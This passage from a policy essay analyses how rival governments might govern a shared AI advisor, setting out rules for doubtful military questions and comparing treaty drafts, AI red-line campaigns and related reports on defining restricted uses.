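This gives an n of about 920. If members ask about batteries more times than that, the precise entry is cheaper. Large countries would probably pass that number quickly. Common subjects therefore need precise rules, and the standing body should spend its time on rare ones.

The members need each ruling before the answer goes out, so the five hours of argument also delay the ministry that asked.

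### Could rivals run the standing body?

If members ask 100,000 questions a day and 1% are doubtful, a committee of diplomats would have to make 1,000 rulings a day, which is impossible. The committee would have to rule on types of question and let the advisor apply the rulings. For Q4, it might let the advisor estimate market prices but never another government's private negotiating limits. The members could probably agree on this, because they all have limits to hide. Agreeing on Q5 would be harder, because the members with the best codebreakers would gain most from an answer.

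The body also needs a rule for when its members cannot agree about a question. If the advisor answers by default, each member can protect its own questions, and if it refuses by default, each can block its rivals' questions, the way American officials held up Iraq's contracts. Refusing is safer because nobody can take back an answer, but the members would tolerate it only if few questions counted as doubtful.

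Governments would have less reason to obstruct questions if the body ruling on them did not know who had asked and applied each ruling to everyone. A government that blocked a question about steel for icy seas would then lose the answer too. This would not work for questions that only one country has a reason to ask.

Rivals could probably settle cases in which each has about as much to lose as to gain. But a side that is ahead in a technology has little reason to agree to a restriction, as Russia's vetoes in the Wassenaar Arrangement suggest, so the default would decide the most important cases.

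### Clauses already drafted for AI

Scher and colleagues designed a body much like this one for AI research. Their draft restricts research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. A Research Controls division, with a representative from each party, sorts this research into "controlled" work, which governments monitor, and "prohibited" work. Scientists and governments can ask the division where the boundary lies. An executive council oversees the system. Its only members at first are the United States and China, and either country can veto a change to the boundary.

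In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body can move the boundary immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The members of a shared advisor could use the same procedure to ban questions temporarily. Temporarily allowing questions would be more dangerous, because members would keep the answers after the permission ended.

The draft doesn't define "materially". It encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, as long as it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities", which the draft also leaves undefined. But a better way to train a drug-discovery model may also work for a general one, so the division would face the same problem as a board considering Q2. Scher and colleagues' precedent for such rulings is the American agency that decides which nuclear information is secret. That agency serves one government,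 so its experience is weak evidence that rival governments could do the job together. The restrictions apply to building AI, so they would not stop a general staff from consulting a model that the treaty permits.

Forethought's proposal comes closer to a rule about use. Its international project would develop AI for everyone's benefit while "preventing destructive or destabilising applications of AI technology". The attached draft treaty explains "safe", "secure" and "beneficial", but not "destructive" or "destabilising". This matters because the country protected by a missile shield would call it defensive, while a rival that relied on missiles to deter attack would call it destabilising. Very fast growth in one country could be destabilising too.

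The draft treaty says that a safe model cannot help "rogue actors" with catastrophic plans, such as making new biological weapons, but this does not cover what member governments may ask. It also promises countries in good standing that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty, but does not say whether answering Q4 would count as a violation. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when the project had achieved AGI, but no committee would decide what is destabilising. The members could define "destabilising" in the constraints on the model's behaviour, but that would be a major decision, so the United States could block any definition it disliked.

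Campaigners for AI "red lines" want governments to ban the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They launched it at the United Nations in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it. One of its examples is a ban on deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". The campaign does not define "facilitate", which could cover anything from a chemistry lesson to a complete weapon design. It endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. It also cites a 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese leaders to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which shows that rivals can accept at least one narrow red line.

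In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed more specific wording in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports a proposal to forbid AI systems from giving information that can "assist malicious actors" in developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed member that asked Q1 would deny being a malicious actor. Several participants suggested relying on existing treaties instead of negotiating new ones. That would work better for biological and chemical weapons than for nuclear weapons, because the NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states and does not forbid them from improving theirs.

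The World Economic Forum (2025) suggests that a good red line is clear, forbids something obviously unacceptable and applies everywhere. A ban on most military questions would fail the second condition, since nearly every state considers it lawful to design its own ships and aircraft. Global Partners' *Drawing the Line* (2026) has a different aim, calling for bans on AI that poses unacceptable risks to human rights. Using AI to design a better submarine battery would not obviously violate such a ban.

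### What the core clause leaves alone

Critics could say that the core clause permits the gains that matter most. A member may not ask for a better missile, but it may ask how to double its growth rate or make cheaper engines, and states can turn part of such gains into arms. Large states already have competent weapons designers, so extra money and better factories might help their armed forces more than another weapon design. The clause might do harm if it reassured governments while the military balance shifted against them.

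A defender can reply that the clause aims only to stop direct help with weapons. A ban on selling rifles to a militia is not a failure just because the militia can still buy food. The nuclear treaties became workable partly because their negotiators banned only explosives, not other military uses.

This is a good defence of the wording, but it gives a government that fears being outgrown no reason to feel safer. How much the clause protects anyone also depends on what other AI the members have. If nothing else is as good as the shared advisor, keeping it away from weapons design denies every member help that it could not get elsewhere. If each member has its own military model that is nearly as good, they give up little by accepting the clause and get little protection from it.
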